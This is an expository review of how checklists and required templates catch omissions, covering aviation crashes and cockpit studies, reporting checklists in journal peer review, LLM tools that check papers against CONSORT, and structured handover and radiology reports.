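For routine work, airlines usually prefer challenge-and-response checklists. The pilots first set the switches and controls from memory, in a fixed order called a flow, then use the checklist to verify the most important items. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes the usual procedure, in which the monitoring pilot, who is not flying, reads out an item (the challenge). The flying pilot looks at it and replies with its state, then the monitoring pilot looks too. Before landing, for example, the challenge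 is "landing gear" and the reply is "down, three green", meaning three green lights show the wheels locked in place.

An omission therefore goes uncorrected only if the pilot misses the item in the flow and the checklist then fails to catch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot forgets a setting on one flight in 500 and the checklist catches nine out of ten such lapses. The aircraft would then take off with the wrong setting once in 5,000 flights. But this assumes the two failures are independent. An interruption that makes a pilot forget the flaps may also make the crew forget the checklist that mentions them.

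### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

This is probably what happened in Detroit on August 16, 1987. The crew of a DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix took off without extending the flaps and slats, movable parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. The airplane hit a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. In *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that with the flaps and slats set properly, the airplane would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet.

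At Northwest, the first officer usually extended the flaps soon after the airplane started to taxi, and didn't have to tell the captain. As a safeguard, the first item on the taxi checklist required both pilots to look at the flap setting and say it aloud. The captain had to call for this checklist, and the first officer had to ask about it if the captain was slow. The cockpit voice recorder didn't pick up either of them doing so.

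The first officer was busy when he would normally have extended the flaps. He was listening to new airport information, then had to work out whether the airplane was light enough for a different, shorter runway. The captain missed a turn, and the controller gave them a new route.

The NTSB also noticed that the taxi checklist had no clear cue. The closing of the last cabin door is a cue before engine start, and the edge of the runway reminds the crew to run the before-takeoff checklist. But a crew can run the taxi checklist at almost any point on the way to the runway. Northwest crews usually finished it within a minute or two of starting to taxi. The NTSB believes that once the pilots of Flight 255 had gone well past that point, they assumed they had already done it.

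An earlier change had removed a second chance to catch the mistake. "Flaps" had been on both the taxi and before-takeoff checklists, a duplication that Republic Airlines meant to be temporary. Northwest bought Republic and its DC-9s in 1986, and that December, eight months before the crash, the airline deleted the item from the before-takeoff checklist. The crew went through most of that checklist in Detroit, so keeping the item might have prevented the crash.

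An alarm should also have warned the pilots that the wing was not ready for takeoff, but it had no electrical power. The NTSB could not determine why, but one possibility was an open circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. The crew's first checklist included an inspection of the circuit breakers, and the first officer spent no more than two seconds on the panels there, which was hardly enough for a real check. A careful inspection might not have helped, because the breaker could have opened later.

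Crashes like this one have happened several times. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) looked at 27 major US airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the lapse with the checklist.

### Designing a list that crews will use

At the NTSB's hearing on the crash, a professor from the University of Miami testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. He had consulted handbooks and found little more than advice to make the type visible and the list easy to handle.

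Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, studied the question for NASA and drew up design guidelines. These are some of their main recommendations:

- The reply should give the actual setting, such as "flaps 11", instead of "set" or "checked".
- Pilots should touch or point to the control while checking it.
- The most critical items should come near the beginning, where an interruption is less likely to cut them off.
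- The order should follow the layout of the cockpit.
- Critical settings that may change before takeoff, such as the flaps, should appear on more than one checklist.
- The last step should be to announce that the checklist is complete.

Northwest's taxi checklist already met several of these standards. Flaps were the first item, both pilots had to state the setting, and the first officer had to announce completion. None of this helped, because nobody started the checklist. Of the recommendations, the duplicate flap item is the most likely to have made a difference.

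Experienced crews also find ways to shorten a well-designed routine. In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener report a field study of how airline pilots used their lists. Some read several items as a single challenge, skipped the flow and used the checklist as a do-list, or never announced that they had finished. Others left out items or whole checklists, often after an interruption. On one type of wide-body airliner, two of the six crews they observed did not perform all the checklists for their flight.

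Dismukes and Berman offer a sympathetic explanation. After hundreds of repetitions, pilots can run through a checklist quickly and with little thought, so reading each line feels slow and clumsy, often when the crew is in a hurry. Surgeons who recite the time-out from memory may do so for the same reason.

### What the recorder showed at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock engaged. The lock holds the rudder and other control surfaces still while the airplane is parked, so that wind can't damage them.

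The crew should have released the lock when starting the engines and then done a flight-control check, moving the controls through their full range to make sure nothing blocked them. Either step would have prevented the accident. The NTSB reports in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots did neither, and that the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of any of the five checklists due before takeoff.

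The investigators then looked at the airplane's previous 175 takeoffs, using data from its quick-access recorder, a backup to the main flight recorder. The crew had not done a complete flight-control check before 98% of those takeoffs.

This is unusually direct evidence of routine omission. Control movements show up in the data, so investigators didn't have to rely on a form or a pilot's memory. There was no observer in the cockpit to make the crew more careful, and the data covered every takeoff in the period, not just a sample. In Copenhagen, researchers needed cameras to find out how much surgical teams were leaving out of their checklist, and the staff knew they were being filmed.

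The company's other safeguards had given no warning. The company had passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly. They relied on the captain's annual simulator tests, where a pilot has every reason to use the checklist properly. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedures, was one of the two pilots on the flight.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) breaks down the data for 176 takeoffs, the last of which was the accident. Before the 175 earlier takeoffs, the crew did two complete checks and 16 partial ones, for example of the rudder alone. They did no check before the other 157 (90%).

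The checks also became rarer. The crew did eight of the 18, including both complete ones, in the first 14 takeoffs and the other ten over the next 161. Choosing 14 as the dividing line makes the decline look as steep as possible, but splitting the takeoffs down the middle also shows a decline, with 13 checks in the first 88 and five in the next 87. The data can't show whether the crew had once done the check every time.

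The NTSB calls this kind of decline procedural drift. A pilot who does the same check hundreds of times without finding a problem may start to see it as pointless. The two Bedford pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for years, so no newcomer was there to be surprised when they skipped the check. According to another pilot who had flown with him, the captain knew the checklists by heart and did not normally ask for them.

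The NTSB suggests that large airlines have some protection against drift because they keep pairing pilots who don't know each other, and strangers need a standard routine. Dismukes and Berman, however, observed more departures from procedures among crews on their first flight together, an average of 22.4 per flight compared with 14.2 for other crews. There were only eight first-flight crews, and most of the difference was in tasks other than checklists. Both could be true if a few flights together improve teamwork but years of flying with only one colleague allow bad habits to take hold.

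The NTSB also suggested that the Bedford crew might not be unusual, and asked the National Business Aviation Association to examine data from other operators. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covered nearly 144,000 flights. Crews did only a partial check before about 16% of takeoffs and none before about 2%, so the Bedford crew were extreme, though incomplete checks were common. The true rates may be higher, because operators who volunteer to have their data monitored are probably more careful than average.

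### What an observer saw on 60 airline flights

Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines because flight recorders can't show whether a pilot looked at a switch before saying "checked". He noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. He and Dismukes counted 899 deviations, 194 of which involved checklists.

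| Checklist deviation | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and used the checklist as a do-list | 48 | 1 |
| Replied without looking, or gave a wrong reply | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the checklist | 13 | 10 |
| All | 194 | 28 (14%) |

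Pilots were much better at catching a checklist that nobody had started than an item missing from one in progress. In ten of the 13 cases where nobody had started the checklist, the other pilot suggested running it. Both pilots know which checklist comes next and can wait for it, whereas a skipped flow is much harder to notice. The first officer on Flight 255 had the same chance to speak up.

The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is a low rate. At one airline, a flight involved 197 challenges and responses, so crews departed from the procedure about 1.6 times for every 100. Dismukes and Berman put the rate well below 1%, since a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways. The deviations were also concentrated in certain crews. Berman saw no more than two on 31 flights, and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews who were lax before takeoff tended to be lax afterwards.

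Most deviations did no harm. On the 31 flights where the researchers traced the consequences, 44 deviations of all kinds led to what they call an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or system setting. Only five of these deviations involved checklists.

Crews caught 32 of the 62 cases in which someone had failed to set up an aircraft system properly. This is the study's closest figure to a detection rate for the mistakes checklists are meant to catch. But not every setting was on a checklist, and the researchers do not separate mistakes crews caught using a checklist from those a pilot happened to notice.

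Rank also affected how many deviations the monitoring pilot caught. Captains caught 27.9% of those made by first officers, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those made by captains. The figures don't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. In simulator experiments that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at a problem, whereas captains gave commands.

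Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether another person would have counted the same events. The crews had agreed to his presence and may have been on their best behaviour. He judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, which can't show what their eyes were on.

### Looking without seeing

A pilot can look straight at a switch in the wrong position and believe it is in the right one. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". On one flight, the captain answered "on" when asked about a valve that was off.

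They trace the problem to expectation. The pilot remembers setting the switch a moment ago and has found it correct on almost every previous flight, so a quick glance tends to confirm what the pilot already believes. The memory may be wrong, because setting a switch today is easy to confuse with setting it on an earlier flight, perhaps only hours ago. The spoken reply can also become so automatic that the pilot gives it before looking.

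Before a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005, someone, apparently a maintenance worker, left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots did not notice when they prepared the cockpit or when they ran the checklists before starting the engines and after takeoff. The cabin lost pressure as the airplane climbed, the crew apparently passed out, and all 121 people on board died. In terms of the earlier model, the crew carried out the check but reached the wrong judgement.

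Careless checking has no immediate penalty. If a switch is nearly always in the right position, a glance and a careful look give the same result on nearly every flight, and pilots may not realise that their habits have slipped. A doctor who has found the allergies listed in each of the last 500 AI-written notes would be in much the same situation.

Dismukes and Berman recommend slowing down and making each check more specific. They praise a first officer who pointed at each switch as he called it out. They also criticise items that cover too much. One airline used the single challenge "pressurization" and the reply "checked" for four switches and two indicators, so a pilot could give the right answer after looking at only one of them. Splitting the item in two would make the check clearer, but a longer list increases the risk of skipping a line.

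These remedies are plausible, but the study did not test them. Dismukes and Berman call their psychological explanations somewhat speculative, and they could not ask the pilots why they departed from procedures. If these explanations are right, a checklist for AI-written notes should have the doctor enter the allergy that the note mentions instead of ticking a box marked "allergies".

### Lists that tick their own items

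An electronic checklist can avoid some of these problems. The simplest kind displays the items and keeps the crew's place. A sensed checklist is also connected to the aircraft, so it can detect whether the flaps are extended or a switch is on, regardless of what the crew expects to see. One manufacturer's version shows completed items in green and unfinished ones in white, and the crew can go straight to the white ones.

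But sensors can't cover every item on a checklist. Only the pilots know, for example, whether they have briefed each other on the departure. They may also stop checking the items that the system marks as complete.

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, examined this risk in a NASA flight simulator with twelve crews from a major airline. They compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions that detected completed items. One still required the crew to acknowledge every item, and the other marked completed items by itself. They found some evidence of a downside to software that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring, but twelve crews are too few to measure how often pilots stop looking. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warn that using software to track skipped items may solve some problems and create others.

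A much older warning device gives better evidence of how pilots come to rely on automation. One pilot is supposed to call out when an airliner is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before a chime sounds. The call is meant to be independent of the chime, in case someone has set the device wrongly. At the hearing on Flight 255, the professor from Miami testified that pilots tended to wait for the chime and then make the call, which turned the chime from a backup into the main system. More than 20 years later, Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed the call or made it late about a third of the time.

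The same reliance could cancel the benefit of a sensed checklist. In the earlier example, the pilot forgot a setting on one flight in 500 and a paper checklist caught nine out of ten lapses, leaving one uncorrected in 5,000 flights. If a sensed checklist catches 99 out of 100, but pilots become careless in the flow and forget the setting on one flight in 50, one lapse in 5,000 flights still goes uncorrected. If the system then breaks down and the crew goes back to paper, the rate rises to one in 500, even if they use the paper checklist as well as before.

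Requiring pilots to acknowledge every item might keep them involved, but they could learn to press the button without looking. Requiring them to acknowledge only unfinished items saves their attention for those items. Designers of software that checks AI-written notes for missing facts must similarly choose whether to show the doctor every fact or only the apparent gaps.

Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, reviewed two decades of airline accidents to judge which ones an electronic checklist might have prevented. Boorman worked for Boeing, which had introduced such a checklist on its 777. A review of past accidents can identify errors the software would have flagged, but it can't show how pilots' habits would change after years of using it. A study by the British regulator, the CAA, included observations of both paper and electronic checklists on commercial flights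 and concluded that the best design depends on many things, including the rest of the cockpit, the crew's workload and their training.

Dismukes and Berman could not compare paper and electronic checklists, because only one of their 60 flights had an electronic one. In 2010 they expected the next generation of electronic checklists to sound an alert if a crew moved to the next phase of flight without completing certain checklists, which would address the kind of lapse that led to the Detroit crash. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how carefully crews check their settings on routine flights when they use paper checklists and when they use electronic ones that sense the settings.

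## Reporting checklists for authors and peer reviewers

Peer review resembles a doctor's check of an AI-written note more closely than checking switches does, because both involve reading a text. Before publishing a study, a medical journal usually asks two or three experts to read the manuscript. Since the 1990s, researchers have drawn up lists of what each type of study should report and tested several ways of using them.

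The best-known list is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), for trials that assign participants to treatments at random. It first appeared in 1996 and was last updated in April 2025. Most research on it uses the 2010 version, which has 25 items, or 37 counting sub-items separately. Item 8a, for example, is "Method used to generate the random allocation sequence".

Suppose a manuscript says, "We randomly assigned 120 patients to the new drug or a placebo. The trial was double-blind." This reads well, but it doesn't explain how the researchers produced the random sequence. If they simply alternated between drug and placebo, the assignment wasn't random. The passage also omits item 9, how they hid the next assignment from the doctors enrolling patients. A doctor who knew that the next patient would get the placebo might delay enrolling someone very ill. "Double-blind" doesn't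 satisfy item 11a either, because authors should say who didn't know which treatment each patient received.

Such gaps are common. For *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), experts assessed 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 62% gave inadequate information on how the assignments were hidden.

### Novices with an item-by-item tool

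*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) compared two reviews of each of 119 manuscripts later published in 24 journals. One was the journal's own first round of peer review, by an average of 2.5 people. The other was by a single early-career researcher, usually a physician, who had never reviewed a trial report and who used a tool called COBPeer after completing online training.

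The tool split eight areas of CONSORT into specific points, and the novice answered yes or no to whether the manuscript reported each one. A single "no" made the area incomplete. Novices also checked whether the main outcome matched the registered one. Pairs of experienced researchers set the standard by judging the manuscripts separately.

| | Novice with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
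| Incomplete CONSORT areas flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete CONSORT areas flagged (false alarms) | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes flagged (false alarms) | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers flagged complete areas about as often as incomplete ones, so their comments barely helped to locate the gaps. On average, they classified 5.0 of the nine areas correctly, while the novices classified 6.4 correctly. A reviewer who flagged nothing would have scored 5.5. But the experts counted only gaps that would seriously hinder someone combining the trial with others, so some of the reviewers' flags on areas counted as complete may have been reasonable requests for more detail.

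The novices' accuracy depended heavily on the item. They caught 16 of the 18 manuscripts with incomplete registration details and wrongly flagged only five of the other 101. For harmful side effects, they caught 97% of the incomplete manuscripts but also flagged 44 of the 48 complete ones. A registration number is a single fact that is easy to look for, but a proper account of harms has many parts, and the tool flagged the whole area if the novice thought any part was missing.

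The comparison was not randomised. The novices only had to check reporting, had trained for it and knew they were in a study. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and the researchers had not asked them to look for these gaps. The study therefore shows how much a dedicated checker can find, but not how much the tool helped.

### Reminders for reviewers and forms for authors

Telling the usual reviewers what to look for takes less work. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials. In one, they randomly assigned 510 manuscripts at seven journals to usual review or to review with a reminder. The reminder was an extra email describing ten important, often neglected CONSORT items, with a request to check for them and ask for any that were missing.

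The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The other trial used a similar list for trial protocols, the plans researchers write beforehand. Among 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it.

Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid, busy reviewers may not want another task and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Some may not have noticed the email. Reviewers may also have asked for missing items that the authors didn't supply, which the trials would not have detected because they measured only what appeared in print.

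An earlier trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* supports the same conclusion. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested both suggesting a checklist to the usual reviewers and adding a statistician. Suggesting a checklist had no significant effect on overall quality, but adding a statistician clearly improved it.

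Journals can also give the checklist to authors. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist based on ARRIVE, the equivalent of CONSORT for animal studies, and to give the page where each item appeared. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

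Trained assessors examined the 672 accepted papers without knowing which authors had received the request. They divided the guidelines into 38 parts, and no paper in either group satisfied them all. The median paper reported 39.5% of the relevant parts with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Reporting improved significantly for only one part, the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Authors usually know these details and can add them in a sentence. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others.

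Authors may fill in reporting checklists as carelessly as surgical teams fill in theirs. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined three checklists published with animal studies and found that they didn't match the papers. Checklists may work better when journals enforce them. Hair and colleagues cite research in which reporting improved more at ten *Nature* journals that required a checklist at first revision than at similar journals. The comparison wasn't randomised, but authors close to publication probably have more reason to comply.

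### An extra reviewer who names each gap

In 2011, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues reported a further trial at *Medicina Clínica*, with 92 papers, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*. All the papers had the usual reviews. A senior statistician also reviewed 51 of them against the relevant guideline and asked for each missing item. For most papers the guideline was STROBE, a list for studies that observe people without assigning treatments. Only five papers were randomised trials.

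The statistician made an average of 13.5 requests per paper and spent about 70 minutes reading the paper and writing the review. Assessors then rated the quality of the revised papers from 1 to 5. Papers with the extra review improved by 0.25 points more than the others, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). In a secondary comparison, 43% of the papers with the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others.

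Part of the problem was that authors acted less on the statistician's requests than on the usual reviewers' comments. Some gaps are also hard to fix during revision. For example, if nobody calculated beforehand how many participants a study needed, the authors can't add that calculation later.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, ran a smaller trial at *BMJ Open* with a more direct measure. All 24 manuscripts came with a CONSORT form completed by the authors, but on arrival they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of eight core items. For half of the manuscripts, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked the eight items and listed each gap with an example of adequate wording. The editor sent this list to the authors with the usual reviews.

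Revised manuscripts with the extra check adequately reported an average of 1.43 more items than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). This figure includes estimated scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected. Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reached the full score of eight, but none of the nine unchecked ones improved to that level. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

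### How far the contrast holds

Chauvin and colleagues counted the gaps that reviewers found, while the other trials measured how complete the revised or published papers were. Authors may not fill every gap a reviewer finds, so comparing 86% detection with a 2.7-point gain in completeness would exaggerate the advantage of the item-by-item check.

The trial by Blanco and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it tested an item-by-item check and measured completeness. The table shows what share of the gaps left under usual practice disappeared with each intervention. For the Blanco trial, it includes only the 18 revised manuscripts because the other trials also excluded rejected papers.

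| Measure | Items reported without it | Items reported with it | Share of gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to reviewers, trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | 66.6% | 69.3% | 8% |
| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 45.6% | 46.1% | 1% |
| Form for authors (Hair and colleagues, medians) | 36.8% | 39.5% | 4% |
| Item-by-item check (Blanco and colleagues) | 73.8% | 93.1% | 74% |

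The difference is large, but 18 manuscripts is a small sample. The confidence interval for the trial-report reminder reaches 24% of gaps closed at its upper end. The interval for the item-by-item check starts at 38%, but it starts at 13% when the analysis includes the rejected manuscripts, and the two intervals then overlap.

ARRIVE also has far more parts than the checklists in the other trials, which had eight to ten items, and some of its questions are hard to judge. For example, Hair and colleagues' assessors agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether authors had stated what they counted as a single unit in their statistics.

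The evidence therefore favours the item-by-item check, though its format may not be the reason. In all three studies of such checks, someone had the separate job of looking for gaps, and time to do it. In the earlier model's terms, these checks changed execution, while a reminder or a form left execution to people who were already busy. Expertise may matter too, although Chauvin and colleagues' novices had little. To separate these causes, a trial would need to give similar reviewers equal time and randomly assign them either a reminder or an item-by-item tool.

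*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found no significant benefit when reviewers used checklists. It combined only two trials, both from *Medicina Clínica*. One appears to have tested suggesting a checklist to reviewers and the other an extra review by a statistician, so the average hides the difference between these two approaches.

None of these trials shows whether checkers stay careful after years of routine work. Speich and colleagues report that the journal *Trials* already employs expert reviewers to check reporting, but give no figures on how well this has lasted. Editors worry that reviewers who have to check reporting will comment less on whether a study is new or important, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

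### An AI assistant for authors

Software could do such a check far more cheaply. AI-written papers may need checking even more. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) cites a study in which a GPT model wrote trial abstracts that were easier to read than the originals but met considerably fewer CONSORT items.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of an assistant offered to authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. NeurIPS asks authors 15 questions, such as whether the paper describes the computing resources used. For each question, GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and explanation, then suggested improvements, which only the authors saw.

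The assistant advised authors to improve between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in each of the 234 submissions, so its advice does little to distinguish a nearly complete paper from one with serious gaps. Of the 63 authors surveyed before and after using it, about 70% found it useful, and about 70% planned to make changes. But of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 called it inaccurate, often because it had asked for something already in the paper. Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how often its advice was right.

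The assistant was also easy to fool. It became more lenient when the researchers used AI to rewrite the explanations, even though some of the new justifications were made up. A tool that reads an author's explanations may judge those instead of the paper itself. Many authors who used the assistant twice mainly wrote longer explanations the second time, and more than half of the explanations they changed at least doubled in length.

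### Missing items compared with present ones

He and colleagues tested 16 models on their 150 trials. They gave each model the article's text and all 37 CONSORT items, and asked it to list only the items that were inadequately reported or didn't apply. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items found with the share of answers that were right.

GPT-5 mini scored highest on inadequately reported items, at 0.385, while flagging every item would have scored 0.26. It scored 0.881 on adequately reported items, but calling everything adequate would have scored 0.82 because these items made up 70% of the total. The models were therefore only modestly better than flagging everything on inadequately reported items, and their performance on adequately reported items was less impressive than it looks. Some models confused item 8a with item 9, treating an explanation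 of how researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it.

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, asked the model about one item at a time and required it to give reasons. They tested this on 50 trial reports that people had labelled. They do not report accuracy on missing items separately, but readers can estimate it from the overall figures, which imply that about a quarter of the items were missing.

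| Model | Present items recognised | Missing items recognised (estimate) | Flags that were right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 81% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 93% | 57% |

These estimates give an F1 score of about 0.7 for missing items, much higher than in the study by He and colleagues, although the models were older. Asking about each item separately may have helped, as it did when models checked medical notes. But the two studies used different papers and labels, and missing items were more common here, so flagging every item would have scored 0.40. Even with an F1 of 0.7, more than a third of the flags would waste the reviewer's time.

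The studies also differ on what counts as an omission. Under CONSORT, authors should report important changes to a trial's methods after it began. When an article mentioned none, the models in He and colleagues' study often answered "not applicable", and the experts marked this wrong because the authors should have addressed the point. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the model counted the lack of any mention as an omission, and the reviewers marked that wrong because there may have been no changes to report. A reader can't tell from such an article whether the methods changed.

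Srinivasan and colleagues left out four such items when they used GPT-4o mini to assess 21,041 trial reports. The share of items reported rose from 27% in articles from 1966 to 1990 to 57% in those from 2010 to 2024. This is consistent with a lasting benefit from CONSORT, but journals and research methods changed in many other ways over those decades. Only 16% of all articles described how the researchers hid the assignments.

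Results also depend on the model. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same 20 trials and instructions. On average, ChatGPT-4o judged the trials 81% complete, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether an article gave its scientific background, and least on whether it explained why the trial had ended. No human experts scored these trials, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. If a journal had required a score of 90%, five of the 20 papers would have passed when scored by ChatGPT-4o and none when scored by either of the other models.

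## Required headings and fields in handovers, radiology reports and AI summaries

A required-element template builds the checklist into the document itself, so a skipped item leaves a visible blank, such as an allergy heading with nothing under it. With a separate reporting checklist, an author can tick an item without covering it in the manuscript.

Required fields don't catch a missing fact that has no field, because the note looks complete without it. A final field for "other information" probably helps only a little, since people in the fault-tree experiments greatly underestimated how much belonged under "other".

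A template also fails if a field contains an answer that nobody gave. Some forms start with "none" in every field, and a language model may write "no known allergies" because medical notes often contain that phrase. The next doctor then can't tell whether the patient has no allergies or nobody asked. An entry such as "not discussed" would make the difference clear, if the form allows it.

### I-PASS, a template for handing over patients

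At the end of a shift, hospital doctors hand their patients over to colleagues, usually with a written list and a short conversation. I-PASS gives both a fixed structure, and its name stands for the five parts:

- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since and the current plan.
- **A**ction list: what the next doctor has to do.
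- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and how to respond.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the doctor taking over repeats the main points.

The last part adds a second reader who needs the information. An outgoing doctor might ask for a blood test at midnight without explaining what to do if the result is low. The incoming doctor may notice the gap while repeating the plan, much as a software tester notices a missing value while writing a test.

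Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied the I-PASS handoff programme at nine paediatric training hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they collected data for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

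| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care, per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors per 100 admissions | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors per 100 admissions | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Length of spoken handover, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The falls in all medical errors, preventable harm and diagnostic errors were statistically significant. The other changes could be due to chance.

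Research nurses also checked 432 written handover documents for nine elements, including allergies, medicines, a to-do list and contingency plans. All nine became more common, as did all five elements the nurses listened for in recorded conversations. Severity ratings and contingency plans became significantly more common at every hospital, but to-do lists did so at only five hospitals. Doctors may already have been writing to-do lists, in which case a heading for them would add little.

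An element could be included in these counts without anyone having thought about it. "Nothing to do" counted as a to-do list, and a statement that the doctor expected no problems counted as a contingency plan, so a doctor could have scored well by entering both phrases for every patient.

### Why the template's share is unknown

Besides introducing a template, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module to study on their own. They also taught senior doctors to observe handovers and give feedback, and promoted the programme with posters and a logo. Every hospital received the whole package, so the study can't separate the effect of the headings from the effect of the training, as Starmer and colleagues acknowledge.

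The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which is reassuring because a general shift in how staff recorded incidents would probably have affected it too. The two doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it came from before or after the change, but the nurses who collected the data did.

Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. The hospital with the largest fall went from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%.

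To isolate the template's effect, researchers would have to assign some hospitals the headings alone and others the training alone. They would also have to follow the hospitals for longer, because the I-PASS measurements ended within a year of the start of training.

### Radiology reports with fields and menus

Radiologists traditionally describe a scan in free text, often by dictation. In structured reporting, they fill in a template or choose phrases from menus. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck ultrasound reports*, Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 doctors on an ultrasound course, nearly all still in training, to one method or the other. Each doctor received two cases with images. Reports written with the template contained 72.4% of the expected elements, compared with 20.5% for free text, and scored 77.3% for accuracy,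 compared with 12.5%.

Much of this gap comes from the scoring. Reports earned points on both scores for recording that healthy areas were normal, so a doctor who correctly described a tumour and nothing else would have lost many points. The researchers also told participants to report any structure missing from the images as unremarkable. In a real report, calling an organ normal when nobody has looked at it would be an error of commission. Weimer and colleagues accept that a report could score well for accuracy without identifying every abnormality.

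A smaller comparison gives better evidence that templates also improve the description of disease. In *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations*, nine examiners produced both structured and free-text reports for 43 patients. The structured reports scored 94.4% for completeness, compared with 45.6% for free text, and 91.1% for detail about abnormalities, compared with 54.5%. But a structured report took 176.5 seconds on average, over a minute longer than free text.

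The difference was even larger in *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting*, where 3% of structured reports and 96% of narrative ones lacked key features. But radiologists wrote the narrative reports during ordinary work, while a dentist wrote the structured ones later for the study. The dentist probably knew better what other dentists need, so the difference can't all be due to the template.

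### A trial in which structured reports were less complete

Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, found the opposite. They had 34 radiology trainees dictate reports on the same 25 brain scans of patients with suspected stroke. Four months later, 16 of them dictated reports on the scans again, while the other 18 used structured reporting software. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

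| | Dictation both times | Dictation, then software |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, first round | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Completeness, second round | 71.7 | 54.3 |
| Accuracy, first round | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| Accuracy, second round | 92.4 | 88.7 |

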